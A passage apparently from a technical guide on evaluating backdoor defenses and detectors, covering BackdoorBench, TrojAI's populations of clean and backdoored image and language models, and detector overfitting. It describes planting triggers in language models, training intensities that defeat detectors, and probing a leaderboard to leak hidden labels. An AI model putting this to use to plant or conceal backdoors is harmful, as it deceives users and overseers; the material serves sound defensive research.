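Class size also limits the poisoning rates that clean-label attacks can use. On CIFAR-100, where a class is 1% of the training set, rates of 5% and 10% are impossible. On Tiny ImageNet, where a class is 0.5%, a rate of 1% is impossible too. GTSRB's 43 classes average about 2.3%, which rules out 5% and 10% for a class of typical size. The evaluation includes at least two clean-label attacks, SIG and LC (label-consistent), which together would lose 896 pairs.

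Allowing for overlap, these two limits would account for about 2,250 of the 3,868 missing pairs. The rest may come from other incompatible methods or failed runs, but this is a guess.

The 2022 total of 8,000 is the number of possible combinations of eight attacks, nine defenses plus an undefended run, five poisoning rates, four datasets and five architectures. It includes combinations that the supplement lists as having no results, such as ANP on VGG-19. The 2024 figure looks more like a count of completed runs.

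Gaps like these can change a ranking. Suppose Defense P scores a DER of 0.95 on two convolutional networks and 0.80 on two others, while Defense Q scores 0.92 on the first two and cannot run on the others. If each defense is averaged over its own results, Q leads by 0.92 to 0.875, although P scored higher on both networks that Q could run on. A fair average uses only the cells where every defense ran, and a separate line should list where each defense could not run.

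### What the results show

The 2024 overview by Wu and colleagues uses PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, and a 5% poisoning rate. Most defenses score a high DER against BadNets on all four datasets, but most score a low DER against Blended, so Wu and colleagues recommend Blended as a strong baseline. Blended is as old as BadNets, so an attack's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to remove.

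The BadNets result is more convincing than it looks. In the 2022 runs, BadNets had a lower undefended ASR on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. If this was also true in 2024, the high scores are not a product of the DER formula, because a lower undefended ASR reduces the maximum DER a defense can reach.

Most defenses have a lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller tasks, and Wu and colleagues conclude that evaluations need larger datasets. The experiment does not show which feature of Tiny ImageNet causes the drop. Tiny ImageNet has more classes than the others and larger images than CIFAR-10, and models are less accurate on it before any attack. In the 2022 version, Wu and colleagues also enlarged the BadNets trigger square for Tiny ImageNet, and they attribute the attack's higher ASR there to this change.

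The fixed poisoning rate also affects datasets differently. Five percent of Tiny ImageNet is 5,000 images, and the target class has only 500 of its own. A dirty-label attack at this rate makes the class about ten times as large as any other, and anyone with access to the training data could spot it by counting labels. On CIFAR-10 the same rate adds roughly 2,250 images to a class of 5,000, which is less obvious. When Wu and colleagues tried ImageNet with 1,000 classes in 2022, they used a rate of 0.1% so that the altered images would not greatly outnumber the target class's own.

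Their first test of a transformer also produced poor results for the defenses. They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, then tried three defenses. Fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse lowered ASR but also damaged clean accuracy. ABL left ASR unchanged for most attacks and lowered it only against BadNets, where it destroyed the model. They kept the settings they had used for convolutional networks, so settings better suited to a transformer might have helped.

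### Why heavier poisoning can weaken an attack

Wu and colleagues found that, without a defense, poisoning more images usually raised the ASR, as an attacker would expect. The ASR also rose under several methods that filter poisoned images, because a filter misses more of them when there are more to find.

Plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse all fine-tune a trained model on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after these defenses first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2022 and repeated the runs with five random seeds. The averages followed nearly the same curves, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

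Their explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts the weights in response to errors, so a model that already classifies the clean images correctly changes very little and its backdoor survives. They checked this with the LC attack. At a 5% rate, the backdoored model classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly before fine-tuning. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning then changed its neurons' outputs much more and weakened the backdoor.

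Heavy poisoning helps other defenses in different ways. ABL isolates the 500 CIFAR-10 images that a model learns fastest and then trains the model to forget them. Against the LC attack at a 5% poisoning rate, all 500 were clean, so ABL had no poisoned images to forget, while at 10% all 500 were poisoned. ANP pruned 328 neurons against the SIG attack at 5% and 466 at 10%, which suggests that heavier poisoning makes the backdoor's neurons easier to identify.

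These three examples share a weakness. LC and SIG are clean-label attacks, so at a 10% rate on CIFAR-10 they may alter every airplane, and the model may never see a normal one during training. Airplanes make up about a tenth of the defender's clean images, so a model that misclassified 70% of them and got nearly everything else right would lose about seven points of accuracy, matching the drop from 99% to 92%. Fine-tuning might then weaken the backdoor mainly by teaching the model what a normal airplane looks like.

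That can't be the whole explanation, because the rise and fall also appears with BadNets, a dirty-label attack, when NAD repairs VGG-19 or MobileNetV3-Large. But on DenseNet-161, the ASR of the same attack under the same defense keeps rising. Measuring accuracy on the fine-tuning images for several dirty-label attacks, at every rate and on each network, would be a good test of the proposed mechanism. The explanation would be much stronger if that accuracy fell whenever ASR did.

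The most dangerous poisoning rate may lie in the middle of the range, so an evaluator who tests only at 0.1% and 10% could miss it.

### Which methods were left out

Wu and colleagues implemented only methods that were either classics or recently published in a leading conference or journal, and that were easy to implement and reproduce. They excluded methods with many steps that depend on outside algorithms or rules of thumb, because these have too many settings or give different results from run to run.

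Leaving out unreliable defenses is reasonable, since a user could not rely on them either. But the scores then cover only the more reproducible defenses, so their average probably overstates how well a typical published defense works when someone else runs it. The exclusion also hides how many methods were rejected. A list of those methods, with a line on what went wrong with each, would be useful evidence.

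The same rule makes the test easier for attacks, because it leaves out unreliable ones that are awkward to include. These attacks may still be a serious threat to users, since an attacker who controls training can run one twenty times and release the one model in which it worked. Stopping every attack in the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a defense also stops the attacks left out.

### Benchmarks for other models and data

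TrojanZoo also covers image classifiers. Wu and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark, say TrojanZoo is the most similar to theirs and count 8 attacks and 14 defenses in it. It adds experiments on the transparency of triggers and on whether a backdoor survives when a user downloads a model and retrains it for a new task. It also examines the trade-off between how well a defense detects backdoors and how well it recovers the model.

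OpenBackdoor covers text, which needs its own attacks and defenses because a trigger can be a word choice or a sentence pattern instead of a group of pixels. Wu and colleagues tried a small text extension in 2022, with two attacks on the language model BERT, three classification datasets and one defense, ONION. ONION looks for words that don't fit their sentence. Both attacks avoid inserting such words, and ONION did poorly against them. ONION would have looked much better on a benchmark whose text triggers were all odd inserted words.

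Diffusion models generate images from noise, often guided by a written prompt, so an evaluator cannot simply count how often a model outputs the target class. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoors in these models by type and gives metrics for each. It also proposes a single evaluation method in which a multimodal language model, one that can process images as well as text, assesses the results. This makes different backdoors easier to compare, but the assessing model's mistakes affect the scores, so an evaluator should check a sample of its assessments by hand.

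BackdoorMBTI extends testing to several kinds of data, including images, text and audio. Most defenses are built for a single kind, so the benchmark is most useful to developers who claim that theirs works on more than one. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers language models that generate open-ended text.

Scores from these benchmarks are not directly comparable. A 10% ASR on a traffic-sign classifier measures a different event from a 10% ASR on an image generator, and a defense's rank in one benchmark gives little information about its rank in another.

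### Are the results current?

The BackdoorBench website promises continuous updates to the code and leaderboard, but its front page doesn't give the date of the latest one. The journal version that Wu and colleagues published in August 2025 reports 11,492 pairs, the same number as in 2024. The published set of pairs therefore seems not to have grown for at least a year, while new attacks and defenses kept appearing. The leaderboard is useful as a set of baselines, but readers who want to know the best current defense will need to look for newer methods elsewhere.

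Researchers still use it, though the two examples here do not show how commonly. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites its leaderboard as evidence that older defenses perform poorly on transformers, and *Long Tailed Backdoor Attack* (Pang, 2026) links to the "v1" branch of the benchmark's code. A paper should name the version it used, because the architectures changed between 2022 and 2024, and VGG-19 gained batch normalization layers. Results under the same network name may therefore come from different networks.

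### Entering a new defense

Suppose a developer has a new method that repairs trained models using 5% of the clean training data. The benchmark provides most of what the developer needs to test it.

1. The developer picks stored models by dataset, architecture, attack and poisoning rate. Each download from the BackdoorBench repository contains the backdoored model and the altered training and test images. A method that filters training data would start from the altered training images instead.
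2. Before any repair, the developer measures ASR and clean accuracy on each model and compares them with the leaderboard's undefended figures. A mismatch usually means an error in loading the model or preparing the images, and it would spoil everything that follows.
3. The developer fixes one group of settings and runs the method on every chosen model. Picking new settings for each attack would give the method information that a real defender lacks.
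4. The developer also trains clean models with the same recipe and repairs those. Each pair in the benchmark includes an attack, so the published grid does not measure the harm a defense does to a model without a backdoor.
5. The developer reports every cell, including failures and combinations that could not run.

Plain fine-tuning is the best first baseline for a new defense because it uses the same clean data and is simple to run. If the new defense doesn't clearly beat it, the added complexity has little benefit. The developer should then look at the attack each defense handles worst, and at attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy separately, before any average or combined score.

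Suppose the new method has a mean DER of 0.93 and the leading defense has 0.92. That lead means little if it comes from one attack or from a few cells that the other method could not run. Much of the original grid used a single random seed, so a difference of 0.01 may also be due to chance. The evidence for the new method is stronger if it matches the leading defense on most attacks and also removes Blended, which most other defenses handle badly.

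### Overfitting to a fixed list of attacks

Anyone can download the attacks in a shared benchmark and test a defense on them repeatedly. A developer who changes the method after each disappointing result gradually fits it to those attacks, even without intending to cheat, much as a student who practices on the exam paper learns its answers.

Part of the effect is luck. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and their average DER varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best will score about 0.019 above their true average. That is enough to take first place on a crowded leaderboard, but rerunning the method on fresh models would remove most of the gain. When many teams do this and only the successful ones publish, the top leaderboard scores become more inflated than any single paper would suggest.

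A defense can also overfit to a benchmark's fixed choices. The 2022 settings always use class 0 as the target and put the BadNets square in the lower right corner. In an extreme case, a defense that covers that corner and retrains class 0 could score very well against BadNets but be useless against the same attack with a different target and corner. Real cases would be subtler, such as a threshold that happens to suit a white square of nine pixels.

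Changing the test images is a poor way to check for this. In their 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues trained models with the square in one corner and tested them with it in another. A model trained with the square in the top left also responded to one in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. If an evaluator moved the square only at test time, the attack might fail even without the defense, which would make the defense look more effective than it is.

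The evaluator has to train new models instead, and the benchmark's code makes this fairly easy. Changing the target class, the trigger's position and pattern, and the random seed removes the details a defense may have learned but keeps the attack's basic method. The seed determines which images the attacker alters. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images had a clear effect on ASR at a 1% poisoning rate and a much smaller one at 10%.

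A developer can also hold some attacks back, for example by developing the method on six of 12 attacks and testing it on the other six only after the settings are final. Each half should include different kinds of trigger, since holding back only patch attacks would test very little. The paper should report results for the two halves separately. If ASR after repair is 3% on the first six and 30% on the others, 30% is the better estimate of ASR against an attack the developer had not seen.

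## Building a set of clean and backdoored models to test detectors

Testing a model detector requires a reference population, which is a collection of models, some clean and some with a known backdoor. Evaluators usually have to train these models themselves, because backdoored models from real attackers are almost never available.

A detector's results on a handful of models can be misleading. Neural Cleanse flagged all six backdoored models in its original tests. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, introduced open-source tools for generating backdoored models in bulk and used them to train a large set of handwritten-digit classifiers with different triggers, batch sizes and poisoning rates. Neural Cleanse found anomalies in only about 18% of them. Weak backdoors may explain part of the gap, since the same settings affected how well the triggers worked.

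Some detectors also need a set of models to learn from. MNTD, the detector in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), trains on shadow models that the defender generates without knowing the attacker's method. A poorly built set can therefore distort the detector itself as well as its score.

TrojAI built an unusually large number of these models. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 dated rounds from June 2020 to December 2024, and Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across them, roughly half with backdoors.

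### Fixing the task and the settings to vary

The evaluator first chooses a task that the models can learn well. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents TrojAI's first full round, in which each model sorts invented traffic signs into five classes. NIST pasted the signs onto photographs of roads and varied the weather, viewing angle, zoom and position, so that every model, clean or backdoored, had to handle the same range of conditions. Synthetic images also let the evaluator control a trigger's exact position and size.

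A badly chosen task can produce models that don't learn what they were meant to. In one malware round, small neural networks classified internet traffic as normal or as coming from infected computers. NIST soon repeated the round with the same data, architectures and attacks, but randomized the network addresses in each packet, because the models could otherwise have learned to recognize particular addresses.

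Next come the settings that differ between models. NIST controlled three in the first round:

- **Architecture:** ResNet50, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121.
- **Trigger size:** about 6% or about 20% of the sign's area, give or take four points.
- **Poisoning rate:** about 10% or about 50% of the images in the target class, give or take five points.

The three settings make 12 combinations. If the 500 backdoored training models were spread evenly, each combination had about 40 models, enough to compare the combinations. NIST also randomly varied the trigger's color and shape (a polygon with 3 to 12 sides) and recorded both.

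This design can show what makes a backdoor hard to detect. In the first round, none of the three controlled settings had a clear relationship with detection scores, but this result applies only to the ranges NIST tried. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists the number of classes as one of the main settings in the second round.

### Planting varied triggers

A detector that can find a solid-colored polygon may miss other kinds of triggers, so later rounds used more varied ones. Reese and colleagues describe models with up to four triggers, each with its own source and target classes. Some triggers worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the image, or only in one color. Others were color filters over the whole image. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could make the model miss an object, report one that was not there, or draw an object's bounding box in the wrong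 place.

Conditional triggers need extra training examples. If a patch should make the model label only class 2 images as class 3, the evaluator also puts the patch on images of other classes and keeps their correct labels. Without these examples, the model may learn to predict class 3 whenever the patch appears, and the set will then contain a simpler backdoor than the one recorded.

The trigger also has to be something an attacker could use. In one round, the models classified PDF files as malicious or harmless from 135 numerical features, and NIST kept a poisoned example only if its altered features could be turned back into a valid PDF. In the text rounds, choosing a trigger involved a trade-off between random words, which people are likely to notice, and common phrases, which users may type by accident.

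After training, the evaluator has to check that the backdoor works. The tools from Karra and colleagues keep separate lists of clean and triggered test files, with each file's true label and the label used in training. They measure performance on clean data, on triggered data, and on clean data from the classes that the attacker altered. The last measure is needed because damage to one class may barely change the average. In a five-class model, a loss of five points on stop signs lowers overall accuracy by only one point.

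### Training clean models that match

If clean and backdoored models differ in anything besides the backdoor, a detector can learn that difference instead. Suppose an evaluator downloads 50 clean language models and makes 50 backdoored ones by fine-tuning the same base model on poisoned data. A detector that measures how far a model's weights are from the base model's will have an AUC of 1.0, but when users download models fine-tuned on clean data, it will flag all of those too.

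To fix this, the evaluator trains a clean model for each backdoored one, with the same architecture, starting weights, number of passes through the data and learning rate, but no poisoned examples. It also helps to include trigger-like patterns with correct labels in the clean models' data. Otherwise a detector might learn to recognize any model trained on colored polygons, whether or not the polygons activate a backdoor.

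Detectors can also pick up differences in the errors models make. Reese and colleagues explain that a badly trained model that consistently confuses two classes can look backdoored. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassification. NIST therefore tried to make all its models as accurate as possible.

Adversarial examples cause similar confusion, because a small patch can also fool a clean model. In *Round 3 is Now Live!*, Kulp-McDowall (2020) announced that the program was moving straight on from the second round, partly because of concerns about false positives in its data. The third round added adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist such patches and other small changes. It used two training methods and three attack strengths, with attacks on either 10% or 30% of the training batches (NIST, *image-classification-dec2020*).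 Adversarial training reduced this confusion but may have caused a new problem, since the level of adversarial training in clean models sometimes correlated with false positives.

Labels can be wrong as well. A software bug in the first round caused some models with no trigger in them to be labeled "poisoned". NIST lists four such models in the training set and two in the test set, although a notice to participants listed two in each. The test set had 100 models. If a perfect detector gave each of the two mislabeled ones a 1% chance of being backdoored, they would add 0.09 to its average cross-entropy, more than a quarter of the maximum allowed to pass the round.

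A simple check can reveal many of these problems before any detector runs. The evaluator trains a small classifier on each model's clean accuracy, training time, file size and other records that should be unrelated to the backdoor, and uses it to predict which models have backdoors. If its AUC on new models is well above 0.5, the clean and backdoored models do not match.

### Entry criteria and the models left over

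Training does not always produce the intended backdoor, so the evaluator sets minimum scores for entering the population.

TrojAI's minimum performance requirements varied with the task. The image classifiers in the first and third rounds were more than 99% accurate. In a 2023 question-answering round, backdoored models needed an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, above 0.75 on both clean and triggered questions. The language models of April 2024 needed an MMLU score above 0.38 and an ASR above 95% for every trigger in the model.

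Reese and colleagues count 28,235 models that never entered a round, compared with 19,264 in the released sets. One sentiment-classification round used 2,664 models and left out 15,464. Some of the leftover models were extras, so these figures are not failure rates. NIST warns in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the public record for the collection, that the models may be poorly trained and should not be considered high quality.

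The limits can also create a shortcut. If backdoors usually fail at the lowest learning rate while clean models train well at every rate, almost every model with the lowest rate will be clean after the evaluator discards the failures. A detector can then use the effects of the learning rate to guess which models are backdoored. Matching each accepted backdoored model with a clean one trained at the same rate removes this shortcut, but discarding failures until the two groups are the same size does not.

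### Keeping records and splitting the set

In the third round, every model came with a file of its training settings, its statistics for each pass through the data, and sample images with the model's outputs for those images. Backdoored models also came with the trigger and example images containing it. A shared table listed the settings of all the models, and a second file explained the table's columns.

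These records let researchers find out later which setting mattered. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize when a known backdoor was active in 40 of the language models trained for the April 2024 round. The probes' average best AUC was 0.998 if the attacker's response had come immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. The learning rate, poisoning rate and number of passes made little difference. A defender without the trigger could not train such probes, but the result shows that evaluators need to vary the position of the response.

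Finally, the evaluator divides the models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a holdout set for checking whether teams have overfitted their detectors to the test set. Models that share a trigger and a base model should go into the same set, because a detector can succeed by memorizing the training models if near-copies of them are in the test set.

### How TrojAI's rounds changed

The table lists ten of the 27 rounds, with set sizes from the final report by Reese and colleagues.

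| Round | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | none |
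| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Image classifier repair, June 2024 | 287 | 24 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |
| Language model repair, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | none |

The organizers released fewer training models over time, partly to encourage more general methods. With over 1,000 labeled examples, a team can train a classifier on the weights and do well without learning much that applies elsewhere. In some rounds, the organizers gave teams only one clean and one backdoored example. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists two training models for April 2024, although the final report gives the number as 12.

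NIST also changed how it made the models. It trained the early image classifiers from scratch, each from different random weights. Object-detection rounds were among the first to start from public pretrained models, and every language-model round did so because training from scratch would have cost too much. Fine-tuned copies of one model have similar weights, so a detector can subtract the original model's weights and examine the difference. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier. Using fine-tuned copies is a fair test for a user who knows which public model an attacker started from, but a poor one for a user who buys a model that a vendor trained privately.

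The triggers in the April 2024 language models were too easy to find. One was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a prompt ended in "mercury", the model completed the phrase because it had seen those words together so often during poisoning, so a detector could recover the trigger by guessing its first word. A backdoor that a real attacker inserted this way would have the same weakness, but a set of models in which every backdoor has it will make detectors look better than they are.

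For the October 2024 models, NIST trained backdoors that change the content of the answer instead of producing a fixed response. One model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. It could also write advertisements that were not in its training data.

### Training more or less than usual

Matched clean models do not help if all the models were trained with the same narrow range of settings. Jun Yan and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They argue that benchmark builders choose settings that plant a backdoor reliably and efficiently, while an attacker trains only once and cares more about avoiding detection.

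The researchers planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, at three training intensities. The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each step.

| | Moderate | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Training stops | When ASR reaches 70% | After 200 passes | When ASR reaches 70% |

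The models classified film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) or hate speech (HSOL), and the trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Yan and colleagues tried three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a phrase that pushes inputs toward one label. The third, Meta Classifier, learns from simple statistics of each layer's weights. They trained it on 100 models, half of them backdoored, with settings from TrojAI's usual ranges.

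All three detectors had done reasonably well on 140 sentiment models from a TrojAI round, where PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and the other two caught 69% each. Yan and colleagues report that both aggressive and conservative training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings, which combined two datasets, three triggers and the three detectors. In the most extreme case, on HSOL, changing the training intensity reduced Meta Classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

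Conservative and aggressive training defeat detectors for different reasons. With conservative training, the model learns the trigger just well enough for the backdoor to work. Its loss on the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that found the right phrase would probably not recognize it as a trigger. After aggressive training, the model reacts to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar phrases, so the search has little to guide it toward the trigger. Aggressive training also moves the weights so far that their statistics are unlike any in Meta Classifier's training set.

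The learning rate for aggressive training was only slightly above TrojAI's usual range of 0.00001 to 0.00004, so the 200 passes through the data probably caused most of the damage. An attacker can easily train for that long.

Yan and colleagues scored only backdoored models, so it is unclear how often the detectors would flag clean models trained in the same unusual way. They also tested only one small model and simple misclassification attacks. The count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO already caught almost none of the moderately trained SST-2 models, so its detection rate could hardly fall further.

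In TrojAI's own analysis, Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors coped well with changes of architecture and source dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on models trained at several intensities. Evaluators can also include several intensities in the test set, and should report hit rates for each one separately.

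### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The criteria for including models in a test population also limit what can be learned from it. TrojAI required strong backdoors, but a weak one may be enough for an attacker who can try many times or whose target model has many users. Weak backdoors require fewer poisoned examples and might leave fainter traces.

Reese and colleagues tested this on leftover models from the 2023 question-answering round. They selected backdoored models that did well on clean questions but scored below 0.75 on triggered ones, with most scoring between 0.1 and 0.4. They then ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, so the detectors worked almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

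The results were different for language models. For the April 2024 round, the researchers found 12 models that met the MMLU limit but had an ASR below 95% for every trigger. Four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance.

Twelve models are too few to measure the size of the fall precisely, and the two rounds differ in too many ways to tell why only one showed it. Still, the weaker models revealed differences among four detectors that the official test could not. A population is more useful if it includes a second group of models that work but miss the ASR limit, scored separately.

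### When each model is large

The language-model rounds contain 194 models, about 1% of TrojAI's total, but take up a quarter of its 3,259 gigabytes of weights. Models from April 2024 average almost 13 gigabytes each, compared with about 0.1 for those from June 2020.

Training many models to keep a few is especially expensive when the models are large. NIST trained 209 models for the April 2024 round, and the released sets contain 24, according to the final report. Even 209 models could not cover every combination of settings, because four learning rates, two poisoning rates, two batch sizes, five training lengths, two fine-tuning methods and two ways of placing the response give 320 combinations, not counting the choice of trigger.

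Running the detectors also takes time. In the third image round, each submission had 36 hours to process 288 models, or 7.5 minutes per model. Detectors for large language models take much longer, so the researchers tested only each team's best detector on the weaker backdoors.

Evaluators can save money in several ways, but each one narrows what the test covers:

- **LoRA** trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. NIST used it for half of the April 2024 models and full fine-tuning for the rest, so a detector had to handle both.
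- **Editing the weights directly** needs very little data. BadEdit, a method that the final report describes, used 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions, and its ASR was often close to 100% on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Clean models would need harmless edits of the same kind, or a detector could simply look for signs of editing.
- **Several triggers in one model** give more backdoors for the same training cost, but they share the same weights and count for less than separate models.

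A small test can still show that a detector does better than chance. If six of 12 test models have backdoors, a detector that gives random scores has a one in 924 chance of a perfect AUC. But six backdoored models are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely, which was also a problem in the Neural Cleanse evaluation. If half of the 136 test models from October 2024 have backdoors, catching all of them would put the true hit rate at 95% or more.

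Suppose a team has the budget to fine-tune 40 language models. It could make 20 matched pairs, each with one clean and one backdoored model, and spread them over three training intensities, both fine-tuning methods and both ways of placing the response. If a detector caught all 20 backdoors with no false alarms, the 95% confidence intervals would still allow a true hit rate as low as 83% and a false positive rate as high as 17%. Those intervals are too wide for screening a large repository. If the team can train more models, it should add clean ones first, because they don't have to pass an ASR test and fewer will be rejected.

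## Testing detectors on models their authors have not seen

Developers who have the test models can keep adjusting a detector until it does well on them. In a sequestered test, the evaluator withholds the models and the developers hand over their software. TrojAI tested detectors this way in every detection round, so its records show how software from many teams performed on models those teams had never seen.

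### How TrojAI ran its tests

Reese and colleagues describe the procedure for a detection round:

1. NIST released a training set of labeled models, and each team used it to build a detector.
2. The team packed the detector and all its software libraries into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any machine, and shared it with NIST.
3. NIST ran the container on the hidden test models, in a virtual machine with one graphics processor and no network connection. The detector had a time limit and had to return a probability for each model.
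4. NIST computed the scores and posted them on a public leaderboard.
5. The team could submit again about 12 hours later.

Teams submitted their detectors to NIST in sealed containers, which had to run without their authors' help. Reese and colleagues decided against sending the test models to the teams because the program wanted automated tools, and researchers could have stepped in whenever the software struggled or found backdoors by examining a model's inputs and outputs themselves. The container also fixes the detector's settings, whose effects the program studied separately. For official results, it had to be able to retrain the detector on a new collection of models, so that the detector would still be useful after the round.

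NIST kept a third set of models, the holdout, and gave teams no feedback on it. At first, it used the holdout to test every detector whose cross-entropy on the test set was below 0.44 (a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69). After NIST began leaving old rounds open for submissions, it used the holdout only when it wanted to check for overfitting.

### How a leaderboard leaks the hidden set

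A team learns a little about the hidden models from each score, so its detector can gradually adapt to them, as it can to a public benchmark. Reese and colleagues compare this to "manual gradient ascent", a series of small steps in whatever direction raises the score. With two submissions a day, a team could collect about 180 scores in three months.

A dishonest team could learn the labels much faster. Suppose the hidden set has 100 models. The team submits a detector that outputs 0.5 for every model except the one with the largest single weight, which gets 0.9. If that model has a backdoor, the average cross-entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.687. If it is clean, the average rises to 0.709. The team now knows one label without having seen the model. It could work out several labels from one score by giving several models different probabilities.

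Limiting submissions and rounding the published scores both slow teams' adaptation to the hidden models. The evaluator should also restrict what a detector can write to its logs, because NIST returned logs to the teams and a detector could use them to describe the hidden models. A holdout set is the better safeguard, but only if the evaluator uses it rarely, because teams that receive a holdout score after every submission can adapt to the holdout too.

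### What the program found about overfitting

Reese and colleagues ran the submissions from the February 2021 image round on all three sets of models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training models and badly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to pass the round. The comparison shows that the earlier versions of the detector failed because they had memorized their training data, which leaderboard scores alone would not have shown.

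In the examples examined, detectors did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams did not seem to have adapted to the test set. In one round, the detector that scored best on the test set had a cross-entropy of 0.322 there and 0.323 on the holdout set.

Other rounds look less reassuring. In the September 2021 question-answering round, the best test-set detector scored 0.307 on the test set and a worse 0.436 on the holdout. Across the first nine rounds, the leading detector did worse on the holdout in seven and better in two, with an average absolute change of 13.8%. Some decline is normal because a detector leads on the test set partly through luck. The holdout models may also have been harder in some rounds, since all five of the best detectors in the question-answering round did worse on them. An evaluator can check this by taking a detector that has had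 no leaderboard feedback and running it on both sets. If it does worse on the holdout by as much as the others, the holdout is probably harder.

A detector can also depend too heavily on the kind of models in its own round. Reese and colleagues ran detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on December models but poorly on both other sets. Another team's August detectors did well on August models, but only a little of that success carried over to the December models, and they did poorly on the February ones. By February, the second team had detectors that worked on the February and August models and were reasonable on the December ones, so detectors can become more general as teams see more varied models. But even though all three rounds used image classifiers, a user with a slightly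 different model could not have relied on most of the detectors.

Moving detectors to another kind of data was harder. According to *TrojAI*, a summary by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran the program, testing covered images, language, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning to explore how far solutions generalize. Reese and colleagues found that techniques for image models often failed on language models. The general idea could carry over, but the teams had to do significant work for each new domain. A good score in one domain is therefore evidence that a team might be able to build a detector for another, but not that the existing software will work there.

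### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues identify two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does, and takes much more computation.

Weight analysis worked best on small models when the team had labeled models for reference. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor changes the weights too little to stand out. TrojAI's largest models had nine billion parameters. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially the later ones with larger models.

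As models grew in the later rounds, NIST also released far fewer training models. A weight classifier learns from labeled examples, so this would have hurt it even if the models had stayed small, and Reese and colleagues also name limited training data as a cause. However, the language models were fine-tuned copies of public models, which makes weight analysis easier. Trigger inversion did well in the later rounds even though weight analysis had this advantage. To isolate the effect of size, an evaluator would have to give detectors the same number of labeled examples for small and large models.

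### Combining several detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, combining their answers should work better than using any one of them. Reese and colleagues tested two ways to combine them in the first nine rounds. LASSO takes a weighted sum of the detectors' probabilities and drops detectors that add little. A support vector machine (SVM) first compresses the probabilities into fewer numbers, then fits a more flexible rule. Both methods were fitted to the detectors' answers on the test models, so a fair comparison has to use the holdout. The table gives holdout cross-entropy for the two combinations and for the detector that did best on the test set.

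| Round | Task | Leading detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Images | 0.281 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| August 2020 | Images | 0.389 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| December 2020 | Images | at least 0.310 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| February 2021 | Images | 0.323 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| May 2021 | Named entities | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
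| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.436 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| January 2022 | Mixed text tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

Both combinations beat the leading detector in five rounds and lost to it in four. Twice, one of them did worse than a detector that always answers 0.5. Reese and colleagues conclude that the best single detector was more reliable. They suspect that the combinations overfitted, partly because the detectors were too similar. The average correlation between two detectors' answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models.

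A second analysis, covering only two rounds, had better results with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. On the December 2020 holdout, a forest using all 17 qualifying detectors had a cross-entropy of 0.148, and one using five of them had 0.149. Forests limited to one team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380. On the April 2021 holdout, a forest using all seven qualifying detectors scored 0.203, although LASSO and the SVM had both lost to the leading detector in that round. Results therefore depend on both how the detectors are combined and whether they come from several teams.

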